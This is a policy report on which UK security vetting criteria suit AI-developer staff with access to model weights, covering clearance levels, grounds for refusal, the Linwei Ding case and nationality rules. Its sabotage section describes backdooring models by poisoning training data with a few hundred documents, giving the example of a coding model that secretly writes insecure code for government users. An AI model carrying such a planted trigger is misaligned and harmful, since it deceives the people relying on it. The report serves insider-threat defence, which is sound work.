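# Vetting AI developers' staff who can reach model weights: which UK security vetting criteria transfer

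## How UK security vetting works and what it tests

National security vetting is the set of checks the UK government makes on people in sensitive posts, in addition to ordinary recruitment checks. Civil servants, members of the armed forces, police officers and defence contractors go through it before they handle secret papers, enter certain guarded sites or work close to public figures at risk of terrorist attack. It is the best-known British test of trustworthiness, and the government designed it to protect the state's own secrets.

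AI developers, the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") AI models, own some files that governments now treat as strategic assets, and a few employees at each company can copy them. The question is which of the UK government's vetting criteria identify a real danger in someone who works at such a company, and which make sense only inside government.

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Training is very long and expensive, but the resulting weights fit on ordinary storage drives. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge, or modify it, for instance by training away the refusals the developer put in. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft, and nobody can recall the copy.

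Weight access is the ability to copy, alter or release a model's weights. An engineer who maintains the storage may well have it, but a chatbot customer does not, because the weights stay on the developer's machines. Copying the weights could give the model to a rival company or a foreign state. Altering them could plant a hidden fault in a system that many people rely on, and releasing them would make the model available to everyone.

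An insider is a person with authorised access who uses it, or lets it be used, to cause harm. This includes an engineer who sells a copy of the model weights and one who hands over a password because somebody has threatened her family. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018), the main public account of vetting policy, takes a narrower view. It lists "disaffected insiders" alongside terrorism, espionage, sabotage and serious organised crime as sources of risk to sensitive assets. But a contented employee under pressure can do as much damage as a disaffected one, and much of the vetting process exists to find people who might come under such pressure.

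### From the sponsor's request to the decision

An organisation, called the sponsor, first decides that a job gives access to something sensitive, and the person who is to fill it is then vetted. UK Security Vetting (UKSV), a Cabinet Office body, carries out most of the checks. Its guidance for applicants, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, states that nobody can apply without a sponsor. The sponsor owns the resulting clearance and must tell UKSV when the holder leaves or no longer needs it. A person can decline vetting but will then not get the post. The Cabinet Office tells employers not to require applicants for vetted jobs to hold a clearance already, unless the job is short and urgent.

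The baseline standard (BPSS) is a recruitment check that the employer carries out before vetting. It covers identity, right to work, employment history and unspent convictions, which are those recent or serious enough that people are still legally expected to disclose them to an ordinary employer. The check is not a clearance. According to version 7.0 of the standard (UK government, 2024), it assesses whether a person is suitable for employment, while vetting assesses whether they are suitable to hold a clearance. The employer has to finish the identity and right-to-work checks before anyone opens a vetting application.

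The applicant then fills in a security questionnaire. It covers background, family, past jobs and addresses, and criminal convictions, and at the higher levels it also covers money and life experiences. UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained* gives a security reason for each topic. Officials ask about overseas connections because the UK has difficult relations with some countries, and about spending to see whether the applicant can sustain it. They ask about matters the applicant keeps private because somebody might use them maliciously, and about family and friends because one of them might influence the applicant inappropriately. Health is considered only where it affects the security of sensitive assets. The questionnaire also asks applicants to declare any associates about whom they have security concerns, and the Cabinet Office instructs them not to tell those associates.

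Next, officials compare the answers with records. At every level above the airport check, they consult police records and those of MI5, the domestic security service. For the higher clearances, they also check credit reference agencies' records. Depending on the level, the searches extend to the applicant's partner and recent former partners, both sets of parents and anyone who shares the applicant's home. A gap or mismatch, such as a job that no official record confirms, may prompt further questions. These checks work only if there are records to search, so the Cabinet Office normally expects three to ten years' UK residence, depending on the level. A shorter stay does not automatically bar an applicant, but it leaves the decision-maker with less information.

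Interviews are routine only for the highest clearances. At lower levels an interview is the exception and usually covers only the concern that prompted it. For the highest clearances, the interview usually lasts about three hours, mostly by video call, and UK Security Vetting warns that it will cover all aspects of the applicant's life. The officer asks about loyalty, honesty and reliability, family relationships, drug taking, finances, general political views, foreign travel and hobbies. Applicants bring three months of bank and card statements, loan agreements, their latest mortgage statement and any court judgments for debt. At this level officials also ask referees who know the applicant well about the applicant's way of life and attitudes, and use their answers to check and add to what the applicant has said.

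The vetting officer then writes a short assessment and ticks two sets of boxes on a form. In the first set, the officer marks the level of concern as low, moderate or high. In the second, the officer approves the clearance, approves it "with risk management", or denies it. The middle option lets officials clear a person while putting safeguards around a particular concern. The form became public in April 2026 after a dispute over the clearance of Peter Mandelson, the former British ambassador to Washington, and the UK government's *Publication regarding events surrounding the granting of Developed Vetting to Peter Mandelson* (2026) includes a blank excerpt.

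A person who fails vetting is told why where possible, though national security or someone else's confidentiality may prevent this. Existing employees and contractors can appeal within the organisation that made the decision, then to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel, an independent body chaired by senior judges. They have 28 days after losing the internal appeal to notify the panel, whose role is only advisory. Outside job applicants cannot use this appeals route, but they can bring a discrimination claim to an employment tribunal or ask the High Court for judicial review.

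### The levels of clearance

How far officials take these steps depends on the clearance level. Most levels are tied to the government's classification of its information, which is based on the harm a leak would do. According to *Government security vetting*, a guide from the Institute for Government think tank, losing OFFICIAL information would cause no more than moderate damage. Losing SECRET information could threaten somebody's life or damage the country's security or international relations, and losing TOP SECRET information could do exceptionally grave damage. The table below follows the UK government's *National security vetting* guidance on clearance levels, as updated in September 2024.

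| Level | Kind of post | Checks | Formal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline standard (BPSS) | Any access to government assets | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | Not a clearance |
| Accreditation Check (AC) | Unescorted access to restricted areas of airports; UK air crew; aviation security trainers | Identity; at least five years of jobs, education and gaps; unspent convictions; government records | Up to 5 years |
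| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) or Level 1B | Work near public figures at risk, with material useful to terrorists, or alone on sites at risk | Baseline standard, plus questionnaire, employer's own records, spent and unspent convictions, MI5 records | 10 years (5 for some contractors) |
| Security Check (SC) | Long-term, frequent, uncontrolled access to SECRET assets | As for CTC, plus credit and financial history | 10 years (7 for some contractors) |
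| Developed Vetting (DV) | Frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET assets; the most sensitive nuclear material | As for SC, plus full review of finances, detailed interview, interviews with referees | 7 years |

The shorter periods apply to contractors whose companies lack a Facility Security Clearance, the government's approval for a firm to hold classified material on its premises. There are also two levels besides the main ones. The Enhanced Security Check adds an interview, a financial questionnaire and an internet questionnaire to SC for certain named roles, including some overseas posts where the holder faces a serious espionage threat. Enhanced Developed Vetting is a level above DV and applies to a very small number of posts.

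The step from SC to DV is the largest in the system. Up to SC, officials mostly search databases, and an applicant with a clean record may never speak to anybody. For DV, an investigating officer also spends hours interviewing the applicant, and referees can contradict the applicant's account. DV can take more than six months, according to the Institute for Government, compared with weeks or less for the baseline standard. That delay would make hiring harder for a company competing for researchers.

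Officials set vetting levels by what a person could do with their access, as well as by the classification of the documents they handle. Both SC and DV extend to people who never handle SECRET or TOP SECRET papers but who could "directly or indirectly bring about the same degree of damage". DV also covers frequent, uncontrolled access to Category I nuclear material, which is dangerous in itself, and the CTC can apply to industrial and commercial sites. A private company's model weights have no government classification, but someone who can copy or alter them might plausibly do damage on the same scale. By that reasoning, weight access resembles the posts that call for SC or DV far more than it resembles ordinary office work, and a baseline check alone would seem inadequate.

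### A snapshot, and what follows it

Even DV describes a person at one moment. Someone who was solvent, happily married and loyal on the day of the interview may be none of these things four years later. The Cabinet Office writes in its policy that the checks "can only offer a 'snapshot'" and that personnel controls cannot provide guarantees. UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* guidance for existing clearance holders, last updated in February 2026, also uses the word "snapshot" and adds that vetting alone does not guarantee future reliability.

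Aftercare is the reporting, review and support that continue while somebody holds a clearance. Holders at CTC level and above must report a change of name or nationality, a new partner, a divorce, and any arrest, caution or conviction beyond minor traffic offences. SC and DV holders must also report large changes in their finances, such as a bankruptcy or a big inheritance, and DV holders must report a new lodger. Reporting legitimate windfalls makes it easier to spot unexplained money that could be a bribe.

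Holders of DV and the enhanced clearances also complete a security appraisal every year, and a line manager or supervisor fills in part of the form. If reminders go unanswered, UK Security Vetting (UKSV) expects the department to act, and the clearance may be suspended or allowed to lapse. Throughout the year, line managers are also supposed to talk to vetted staff about security, notice negligent or inappropriate behaviour, and report concerns promptly to the security unit. UKSV tells holders to think of a clearance as a credential they have to maintain.

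Clearances are formally renewed at the intervals in the table, though the official who owns the risk can shorten them for one person or a whole category of staff. At renewal the holder fills in the questionnaire again and officials repeat the checks, but for DV they may leave out the interviews with referees. The Institute for Government notes that in 2023 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised unacceptable delays and pointed to the added risk from DV holders who had gone longer than planned without a review. Performance has since improved, but reviews can still be seven or ten years apart, which is longer than most of today's frontier AI developers have been training large models. For these companies, the parts of the system that operate between reviews probably matter more than the reviews themselves.

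### The four grounds for refusal

All this effort serves a short list of questions. In the policy statement annexed to its 2018 document, the Cabinet Office gives four grounds on which a department may refuse or withdraw a clearance:

1. The person has been involved in, or has a connection with, activities, organisations or individuals associated with the threats that the statement describes, or with similar new threats.
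2. Personal circumstances, or past or present conduct, indicate that the person may be susceptible to pressure or improper influence.
3. Instances of dishonesty or lack of integrity cast doubt on the person's reliability.
4. Other behaviour or circumstances indicate unreliability.

The vetting grounds require quite different kinds of evidence. The ground about links covers the applicant's associates as well as the applicant, so a brother's activities can raise a concern. The most important facts for this ground are usually in MI5's files. MI5 advises the sponsor on how relevant and significant its information is, but the sponsor can still grant the clearance.

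Judging susceptibility to pressure means predicting what an applicant might do, so a heavy debt, a secret, or a relative whom a hostile government could arrest may be enough to raise the question, even if the applicant has done nothing wrong. Dishonesty requires something the applicant actually did. The last ground is a catch-all, and the Cabinet Office elsewhere gives examples of what might fall under it, such as carelessness, lack of discretion, disregard for security controls and poor judgement.

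A single fact can be relevant to more than one ground, and officials may interpret it differently under each. Suppose an applicant has heavy credit-card debt. If she can manage the repayments, the debt is of no concern; the Cabinet Office tells applicants not to worry about mortgages, credit cards or student loans that they can afford. If she cannot, officials may think her vulnerable to somebody who offers money. If she leaves the debt off the form, they may refuse her for dishonesty, even if declaring it would have done her no harm. UKSV's advice on the interview begins with an instruction to be completely honest.

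Subversion comes under the ground about links, through the threats that ground refers to, rather than being one of the four grounds itself. In the policy statement, the Cabinet Office names terrorism, espionage and "other actions that could threaten the United Kingdom". It adds sabotage and serious organised crime in the introduction to the same document, and mentions the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction where it discusses MI5 records. Only in the questions and answers at the back does it list people who wish to "overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy by political, industrial or violent means", the official formula for subversion. A department that wanted to refuse an applicant over links to such people would presumably treat subversion as one of the "other actions" and rely on the ground about links.

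The document contains several lists of threats that do not match. This looks more like untidy drafting than deliberate policy, but it matters in practice because the first ground is open-ended. It covers any threat to the country that officials recognise, including ones nobody had thought of in 2018, so a department could apply it to the theft of model weights by a foreign state without amending the text. This openness also makes the criterion harder to borrow. A company that stretched the list of threats would be deciding for itself which associations make an employee suspect, without a government department's accountability to ministers, Parliament and the courts.

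The Cabinet Office includes "extreme beliefs" among the personal factors that officials may consider. Interviewers ask about applicants' general political views, but not which party they support. The Cabinet Office also assures former activists that MI5 does not keep records on people merely because they are politically active.

### How officials weigh a case

The Institute for Government says that vetting has no set criteria for passing or failing, and that the assessor weighs the favourable and unfavourable information together against the needs of the role. The four grounds cover what may count against a person but set no threshold for failing them.

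Officials weigh a list of factors instead of applying a threshold. When conduct raises a concern, the assessor considers how serious it was, how often it happened, in what circumstances and why, whether somebody could use it to coerce the person, and what it implies about trustworthiness. Recent, serious and repeated offences weigh more than old and isolated ones. Openness counts in the applicant's favour, as does evidence that the applicant has dealt with the problem or probably will. The Cabinet Office says personal circumstances or behaviour matter to security only if they expose the person to pressure or improper influence, or may lead the person to commit security breaches.

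This limit also means that vetting does not judge character in general. Sir Oliver Robbins, who headed the Foreign Office when it cleared Mandelson, told a committee of the UK Parliament that vetting exists to protect national security, not to determine fitness for office or reputational risk. He was defending his own decision, but the Institute for Government describes the purpose similarly. An employer that adopted the criteria to avoid embarrassing hires would be using them for a purpose they were not designed for.

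Outsiders cannot see what thresholds officials apply in practice. The minister Dan Jarvis declined to say how many DV applicants in 2025 were approved, approved with risk management or refused, saying the figures would reveal something about the thresholds (Parallel Parliament, *Cabinet Office*, 2026). A company can copy the published factors but not the standard experienced officials use to apply them, so two companies using the same four grounds might well reach opposite decisions about the same engineer.

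### Which version is in force

The text quoted here is from version 4.0 of the Cabinet Office's *HMG personnel security controls*, dated May 2018, which appears to be still in force. The Cabinet Office first issued the document in July 2010 and revised it five times by May 2018, the last time to reflect new data protection law. Its web page still offered the document in early December 2026, with no notice of withdrawal. The government's 2024 guidance on clearance levels refers readers to it for the duties of clearance holders, and UKSV's February 2026 guidance does so for a summary of policy. This is not official confirmation, but those references would very probably have changed if the document had been replaced.

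Parts of the 2018 text are nonetheless out of date. It describes three levels of clearance above the baseline standard and omits the Accreditation Check and Level 1B, which were added to the UK government's *Security policy framework* (2014) in February and December 2022, according to its version history. The Cabinet Office also wrote in 2018 that the department requiring a clearance always makes the decision, but UKSV now tells applicants that it may decide itself. The government has since suspended departments' power to overrule UKSV, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Dame Antonia Romeo DCB, Cabinet Secretary* (2026), a summary of the civil service head's letter to MPs in May.

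More changes may follow. The Prime Minister commissioned a review of the vetting system under Sir Adrian Fulford, which the government announced to Parliament on 20 April 2026. The UK government's *Vetting Review Terms of Reference* (2026) describes the review as short, and in May the Cabinet Secretary expected it to take about two months. The UK Parliament's *Mandelson report* (2026) news page shows that in mid-October the chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee was still asking when the government would publish it. The Mandelson affair mostly raised questions about who decides and who learns of the decision, so the review seems unlikely to remove the four grounds, though it could change how officials apply them.

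### Two tests for each criterion

A criterion that works for the civil service may fail at an AI developer for either of two reasons, so each criterion has to pass two tests.

The first test is whether the criterion tracks a real risk at an AI developer, meaning that the trait or connection could plausibly lead someone to copy, alter or release model weights. Vulnerability to blackmail passes this test, because a person with a damaging secret may hand over a file to keep it quiet, whether they work for a ministry or a company. The link is harder to trace for other criteria, because the state wrote them with threats to itself in mind. A wish to bring down parliamentary democracy is an obvious worry in a defence official, but it is much less clear what it implies about how an engineer would handle model weights.

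The second test is whether a private employer can apply the criterion fairly and lawfully. The employer needs some way to obtain the evidence and a legal right to ask for it, and the employee needs a real chance to answer. The state has advantages that a company acting alone lacks. Its officials can consult MI5 and take spent convictions into account, data protection law allows exemptions where national security requires them, and an independent panel hears appeals from existing staff. A criterion can therefore do well on the first test and badly on the second. Links to a foreign intelligence service, for example, are among the most important facts about an employee with weight access, but also among the hardest for an employer to establish on its own.

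## Links to espionage and sabotage, and nationality as a substitute for evidence

The ground about links applies to an applicant's associates as well as the applicant, and covers both "involvement" and "connection". Involvement means taking part, for instance by passing documents to a foreign intelligence service. Connection is much broader, and can arise from a relative who only supports spies or terrorists. The Cabinet Office expects MI5's records to raise such concerns in only a small number of cases.

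The criterion is loose because a vetting officer is deciding whether to give someone access that could do great damage. A serious doubt may be enough to refuse, without proof that the applicant has broken a law or intends to, whereas a criminal court needs proof of what someone did before punishing them. A developer that adopted the criterion would also adopt vetting's lower standard of proof and apply it to people's jobs.

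### Espionage and sabotage at an AI developer

Espionage against a ministry usually means passing on secret papers. The closest equivalent at an AI developer is copying a model's weights for a foreign state, though a spy might also want the training secrets, meaning the methods, code and hardware designs behind the model. A state with the weights can run that model at once. With the training secrets, it could build its own models for years afterwards, but only if it also has the chips, money and engineers.

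Sabotage here means tampering with the model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish attacks that make a model perform worse from attacks that plant hidden behaviour in it, which they call "model subversion". An example of the latter is a coding model that writes insecure software only for government users. This report counts both kinds as sabotage, because "subversion" in UK vetting means an attack on parliamentary democracy. Ordinary performance tests should expose a model that has become worse, but a planted behaviour can stay hidden until a particular phrase or setting triggers it, perhaps long after testing.

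Most of these attacks go through the training data. Developers gather much of the data for a model's initial training from the public internet, so an outsider can poison it by posting the right text. They then adjust the model with smaller, mostly private collections of examples and ratings, and an attacker usually needs an insider to poison those. Poisoning can take very little data. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic researchers who planted a trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters with 250 malicious documents. Crude edits to the weights are easier to catch, because developers save copies of the model throughout training and can compare them.

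An engineer who prepares training examples may be able to change the weights without being able to download them. If a company applied the espionage and sabotage criterion only to people with permission to copy the weights, it would cover espionage fairly well and sabotage badly. Banerjee and Aarne also single out executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. A check for foreign links would do little to detect an executive who wanted power for himself.

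The criterion also fits theft for a commercial rival badly. If an engineer takes the weights to a competitor in the same city, the developer loses roughly what it would have lost to a spy. The country may lose nothing, provided the competitor guards the files as well as the developer did. Similarly, under Britain's National Security Act 2023, taking a trade secret is a national security offence only where there is a link to a foreign power. Vetting officials have no particular reason to worry about an applicant's ties to a rival firm, but the developer does, so it also needs a rule on conflicts of interest.

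### Linwei Ding at Google

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who worked for Google in California, has produced an unusually detailed public account of an insider at a large AI developer. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleges that he started work in May 2019 on the software that runs Google's AI data centres, and copied confidential files from 21 May 2022 until May 2023. He pasted material from Google's documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. This helped him evade immediate detection, although Google monitored and logged file transfers.

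Ding took designs and software. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, published after the trial, lists information about Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, its networking cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. The list does not include model weights. The counts vary with the date and with what prosecutors counted. The first indictment mentioned more than 500 files, and the Justice Department later referred to more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. The government's total was 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

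Ding seems to have taken them mainly to further his own business career. About three weeks after the first uploads, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed him about an offer to become its chief technology officer at roughly $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent the five months from late October 2022 in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded another company, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for training large models. According to a Zhisuan document he circulated, the company had experience with Google's platform and would only need to "replicate and upgrade" it. Late that year he also applied to a government-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of the schemes China uses to attract people with technical skills.

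On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned. Google learned on about 29 December that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing in November as its chief executive, and only then checked his past network activity and discovered the year of earlier uploads. Its investigators also watched video of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, Ding had let the colleague do this in December 2023 to hide that he was in China.

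In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. He ruled that prosecutors had not produced enough evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports a $2,500 fine, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports a $25,000 fine.

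The espionage charge failed even though the American offence is fairly broad. Chhabria had held earlier in the case that a foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, as Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors still had to show that when Ding stole the files, he intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Chhabria found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with that government. In remarks quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he said the evidence merely suggested that by late 2023 Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government".

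Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) counts five Chinese entities among the targets. The US government therefore continued to treat the theft as a foreign policy matter after a court had found it to be a commercial crime. According to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, the ruling depended on the distinction between a commercial recipient in China and the Chinese government.

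Vetting under this criterion would probably have found nothing when Google hired him in 2019. The uploads, the job offer and the two companies all came at least three years later, and nothing in the public evidence suggests that he had any connection in 2019 that a security service would have recorded. Even a repeat check in early 2023 would have found a link to a start-up rather than to an intelligence agency. He had already copied the files by the time of his talent plan application, and an official applying the UK ground strictly might have found no reason to act before then.

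Google had better chances of catching him while he worked there. His employment agreement already restricted outside work that competed with Google's business, and he never told the company about Rongshu or Zhisuan. Google told staff to report remote work from abroad and automatically limited the network access of anyone travelling to China. He spoke publicly at an investor conference, and evidence of his first uploads was in the company's own logs for about nineteen months. These are all matters of aftercare and monitoring, most of which can be done without a security service.

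A crude ban on Chinese nationals would have stopped him in 2019, and opponents of nationality rules have to admit this. Whether one success justifies the ban depends on how many other people it would shut out and how many thieves it would let through.

### Applicants with false identities

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in a stock market filing that people using false identities have applied for jobs there and that it expects more to do so. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports this warning alongside other recent incidents, including the discovery of a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room.

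A check at hiring can work much better against an impostor than it could have against Ding, because the impostor is already lying on the day of the check. The check should confirm identity before looking for hostile links. If the name is false, officials will search somebody else's records, or nobody's, and find no such links. A nationality rule fails even more clearly, since an impostor can claim whichever nationality the employer prefers.

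The useful evidence comes from the checks in the UK's baseline standard: identity documents, right to work, and confirmation from past employers that they employed this person. A private company can lawfully collect all of it. It can also meet the applicant face to face and check that the person who starts work is the person it interviewed. For the highest clearances, officials also talk to referees, and years of acquaintance would be harder for an impostor to fake than a document. A developer should therefore confirm an applicant's identity before asking about their associates.

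Even a perfect identity check would not stop state-backed groups or competitors from putting pressure on genuine employees after they join, which is the other danger in Anthropic's filing.

### From missing records to nationality

The criterion on links to espionage and sabotage depends on security service records. A private employer does not have those records but still has to decide whom to trust with the weights. Even a careful company can therefore end up sorting its engineers by nationality, the closest substitute it can observe.

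The criterion depends mostly on security service records, at least for the strongest evidence. An applicant who works for a foreign intelligence agency will not disclose it on the form, and a former employer is unlikely to know. But MI5 can only have a record of somebody who has come to its notice, or whose relatives or associates have. A clean result therefore means less for a person whom a foreign service recruited last month, or who has only just arrived in the country. Vetting officials also learn about links from UK Security Vetting interviews, where an honest applicant may mention some that no file records.

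The UK expects three to ten years' residence because of the limits of those files. For SC, the usual figure is five continuous years immediately before the application, according to *Understanding SC clearance criteria and what applicants need to know*, a guide on the recruitment site Security Cleared Jobs. At the lower end, the Welsh Parliament (Senedd) asks job applicants whether they have lived in the UK for three years, because everyone it appoints is vetted, according to its *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020).

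A residence rule is different from a nationality rule, though the same people often fail both. A British citizen who has just returned from eight years at American universities may fail a residence test that a Chinese citizen who grew up in Manchester passes. The residence rule concerns how much officials can find out about an applicant. A short stay in the UK leaves them with few records, and a company is mistaken if it treats that lack of records as evidence for or against the applicant.

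Thin files would be common for AI developers. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, that in July 2023 roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites a tracker by the think tank MacroPolo, in which 38 percent of researchers publishing at leading AI conferences had first degrees from China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. According to the same tracker, 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers, presumably those in its sample, now work at American institutions.

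These figures cover birth and education, and some of the people counted became American citizens long ago. They don't cover Britain, but a British developer recruits from the same international pool. If it required ten years' residence for access to weights, it would lose many experienced candidates and most new arrivals, and would gain only fuller records on those who remained.

Employers can gather some evidence of their own. They cannot search MI5's files, and whether the state should do so on their behalf is a question for government. But they can check company registers, patents, conference programmes and published papers, and ask staff to declare outside jobs and investments. Google eventually learned about Ding's presentation in Beijing without using secret files. American companies can also hire investigators, though California law complicates this by letting candidates request a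 copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent companies from running foreign-influence checks at all, because candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

Using nationality in place of missing records is the weakest part of the argument. Nationality is somewhat informative, because a government usually finds it easier to approach its own citizens, who speak the language, visit home and may have relatives within its reach. UK officials ask about nationality, but according to UK Security Vetting, relatively few posts are now reserved for UK nationals. Officials treat a foreign passport as a reason to ask more questions, and are supposed to decide based on the answers.

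A ban on a nationality excludes people without assessing them individually. In an invented example, a developer has 1,000 engineers, 300 of whom hold the nationality that worries it, and two engineers would steal the weights, one from each group. A ban would stop one theft, but it would also remove 299 innocent people and leave the other thief in place, perhaps under less scrutiny than before. The threat to a real developer might be more concentrated in one group, but the risk among the 300 would have to be enormously higher before the company could infer much about any one of them from nationality.

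Suspicion based on nationality can also distort how people judge a case afterwards. In April 2025, before Ding's trial, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case had it involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still refused to dismiss the charges, and he later upheld the theft convictions.

### Deemed exports and the June 2026 controls

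The law sometimes requires employers to consider nationality. Under the US Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague in the United States counts as an export to that colleague's country, known as a "deemed export". The rule does not treat US citizens, permanent residents, or people with refugee or asylum status as foreign. A researcher may therefore stop needing a licence when she receives her green card, even though her friends, family and loyalties have not changed.

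Where the rule applies, the company needs a licence for each foreign employee unless an exception applies. Officials read the person's résumé for signs that the technology might leak abroad, and the company must keep the employee away from the controlled work until the officials decide. Exceptions let companies share some technology with nationals of partner countries, but as Just Security points out, no comparable exception exists for Chinese nationals. Under separate rules for defence-related technical data, US policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

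AI models complicate this further. A defence manufacturer knows which drawings to lock away, but a developer's internal model can produce controlled information on request, and nobody may know in advance that an answer will count as controlled. Just Security therefore recommends logging what employees ask such models and what the models answer, as well as who opened which file. It suggests excluding Chinese nationals from work designed to draw out weapons-related answers, such as some safety tests on chemical or biological weapons, rather than from the models in general.

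The US government went much further on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department's export control bureau told Anthropic that it needed a licence to supply two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any other country or to any foreign person, including those inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access to both models worldwide. It also had to stop its own foreign employees from using them. After about two weeks of negotiation, the department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access.

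The order covered use of the models, which is much broader than access to their weights. Foreign employees who could only type questions into a model lost access, as did foreign engineers who could copy it. Their American colleagues were not restricted, whatever their contacts abroad. The order was therefore poorly targeted as a measure against insiders, though it may have had other purposes. It applied to only two models, but the department could impose the same restriction on another developer's next release. According to Just Security, The Information had reported that officials earlier suggested barring foreign employees of American developers from frontier models, but dropped the idea after companies objected.

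A regulator may order a developer to sort its staff by citizenship, even if the developer dislikes nationality rules and has decent evidence about those staff. Such a developer should keep one list of people who legally need a licence and another of people whose circumstances give cause for concern. Some people will be on both lists, but the overlap may be small.

### Asking about contacts instead

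American arms-export law contains a better model. Section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on defence goods and technical data, does not prohibit access on the basis of nationality alone. It permits certain transfers to an employee if the employee holds a clearance from the host government, or if the employer has screened its staff for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. According to Just Security, this covers travelling to those countries regularly, staying in touch with their citizens or agents, having business or financial interests there, and any other behaviour that suggests the material might be diverted there.

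The State Department wrote the section for foreign companies that receive American defence equipment and employ people of several nationalities. An AI developer could borrow the method but could not claim the legal exemption for its own staff. The method still suits the problem because it considers what people do, applies equally to citizens and foreigners, and uses facts that an employer can ask about. Employees can also respond to concerns by explaining a trip or giving up a directorship, whereas they cannot change where they were born.

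Ding might well have passed a test for substantive contacts in 2019, depending on how the company treated ordinary ties with home. By early 2023 he had spent months in China and taken part in fundraising for a Chinese company, and the indictment alleges that potential investors were told he owned 20 percent of its shares. Those are substantive contacts on any reading, whereas a search for intelligence links would probably have missed a commercial thief like him. Because he hid the contacts, the test would have caught him only if Google had repeated it and compared his answers with travel and company records.

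Foreign contact may also become a proxy for nationality. Almost everyone who grew up in China has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, starting with their parents. If a developer treats a weekly phone call home as a warning sign, it will exclude the same people as a rule based on passports. Vetting questions need to separate ordinary family life from dealings with a state, its companies or its recruitment schemes. The purpose of travel matters more than the number of trips.

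Just Security proposes questioning staff in more depth the more access they have. Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of official lists of restricted people. Those who work with unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests would have their contacts reviewed. The few who can move the weights or disable a model's safeguards would face something closer to a government clearance, covering foreign influence and financial weakness. This seems right for the criterion about links to espionage and sabotage, provided the company includes people who can tamper with training data in the most heavily vetted group.

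### What discrimination law permits

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 treats nationality and national origins as part of race. An employer that refuses somebody access to model weights because she is Chinese is therefore committing direct race discrimination, and apart from narrow exceptions, a sensible business reason is no defence. The same applies if it turns down a British engineer because his wife is Chinese. Applicants can also challenge the state's own vetting at a tribunal, so it has no blanket immunity.

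A residence requirement or a question about contacts is easier to defend. Both apply to everyone on paper but weigh more heavily on foreign nationals, so they may be indirect discrimination. An employer can justify indirect discrimination if the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. Protecting the weights of a powerful model is surely a legitimate aim, but proportionality is harder to show. Requiring five years' residence looks defensible for a handful of people who can copy the weights, but not for the whole company.

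The Act also has a security exception. Under section 192, a person does not break the law by doing something to safeguard national security, if it is proportionate to do it for that purpose. The wording does not limit this to government, so a developer could in principle rely on it. The developer would have to convince a tribunal that it was protecting the nation and not only its own product, so the distinction between a spy and a commercial thief matters here too. The Act also permits discrimination by nationality, and rules about length of residence, where legislation requires them or where an employer acts under arrangements that a minister has approved. A developer with such an approval would have a much stronger legal position than one that wrote its own policy.

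US law instead treats national origin and citizenship separately. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids many employers to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring and firing, but it protects only citizens, refugees, people with asylum and some permanent residents. It therefore gives a researcher on a temporary work visa little protection against a rule that admits only US citizens. She has a better claim under Title VII if the company accepts Canadians and Germans on the same visa and rejects only people from China, because the rule then appears to discriminate by national origin.

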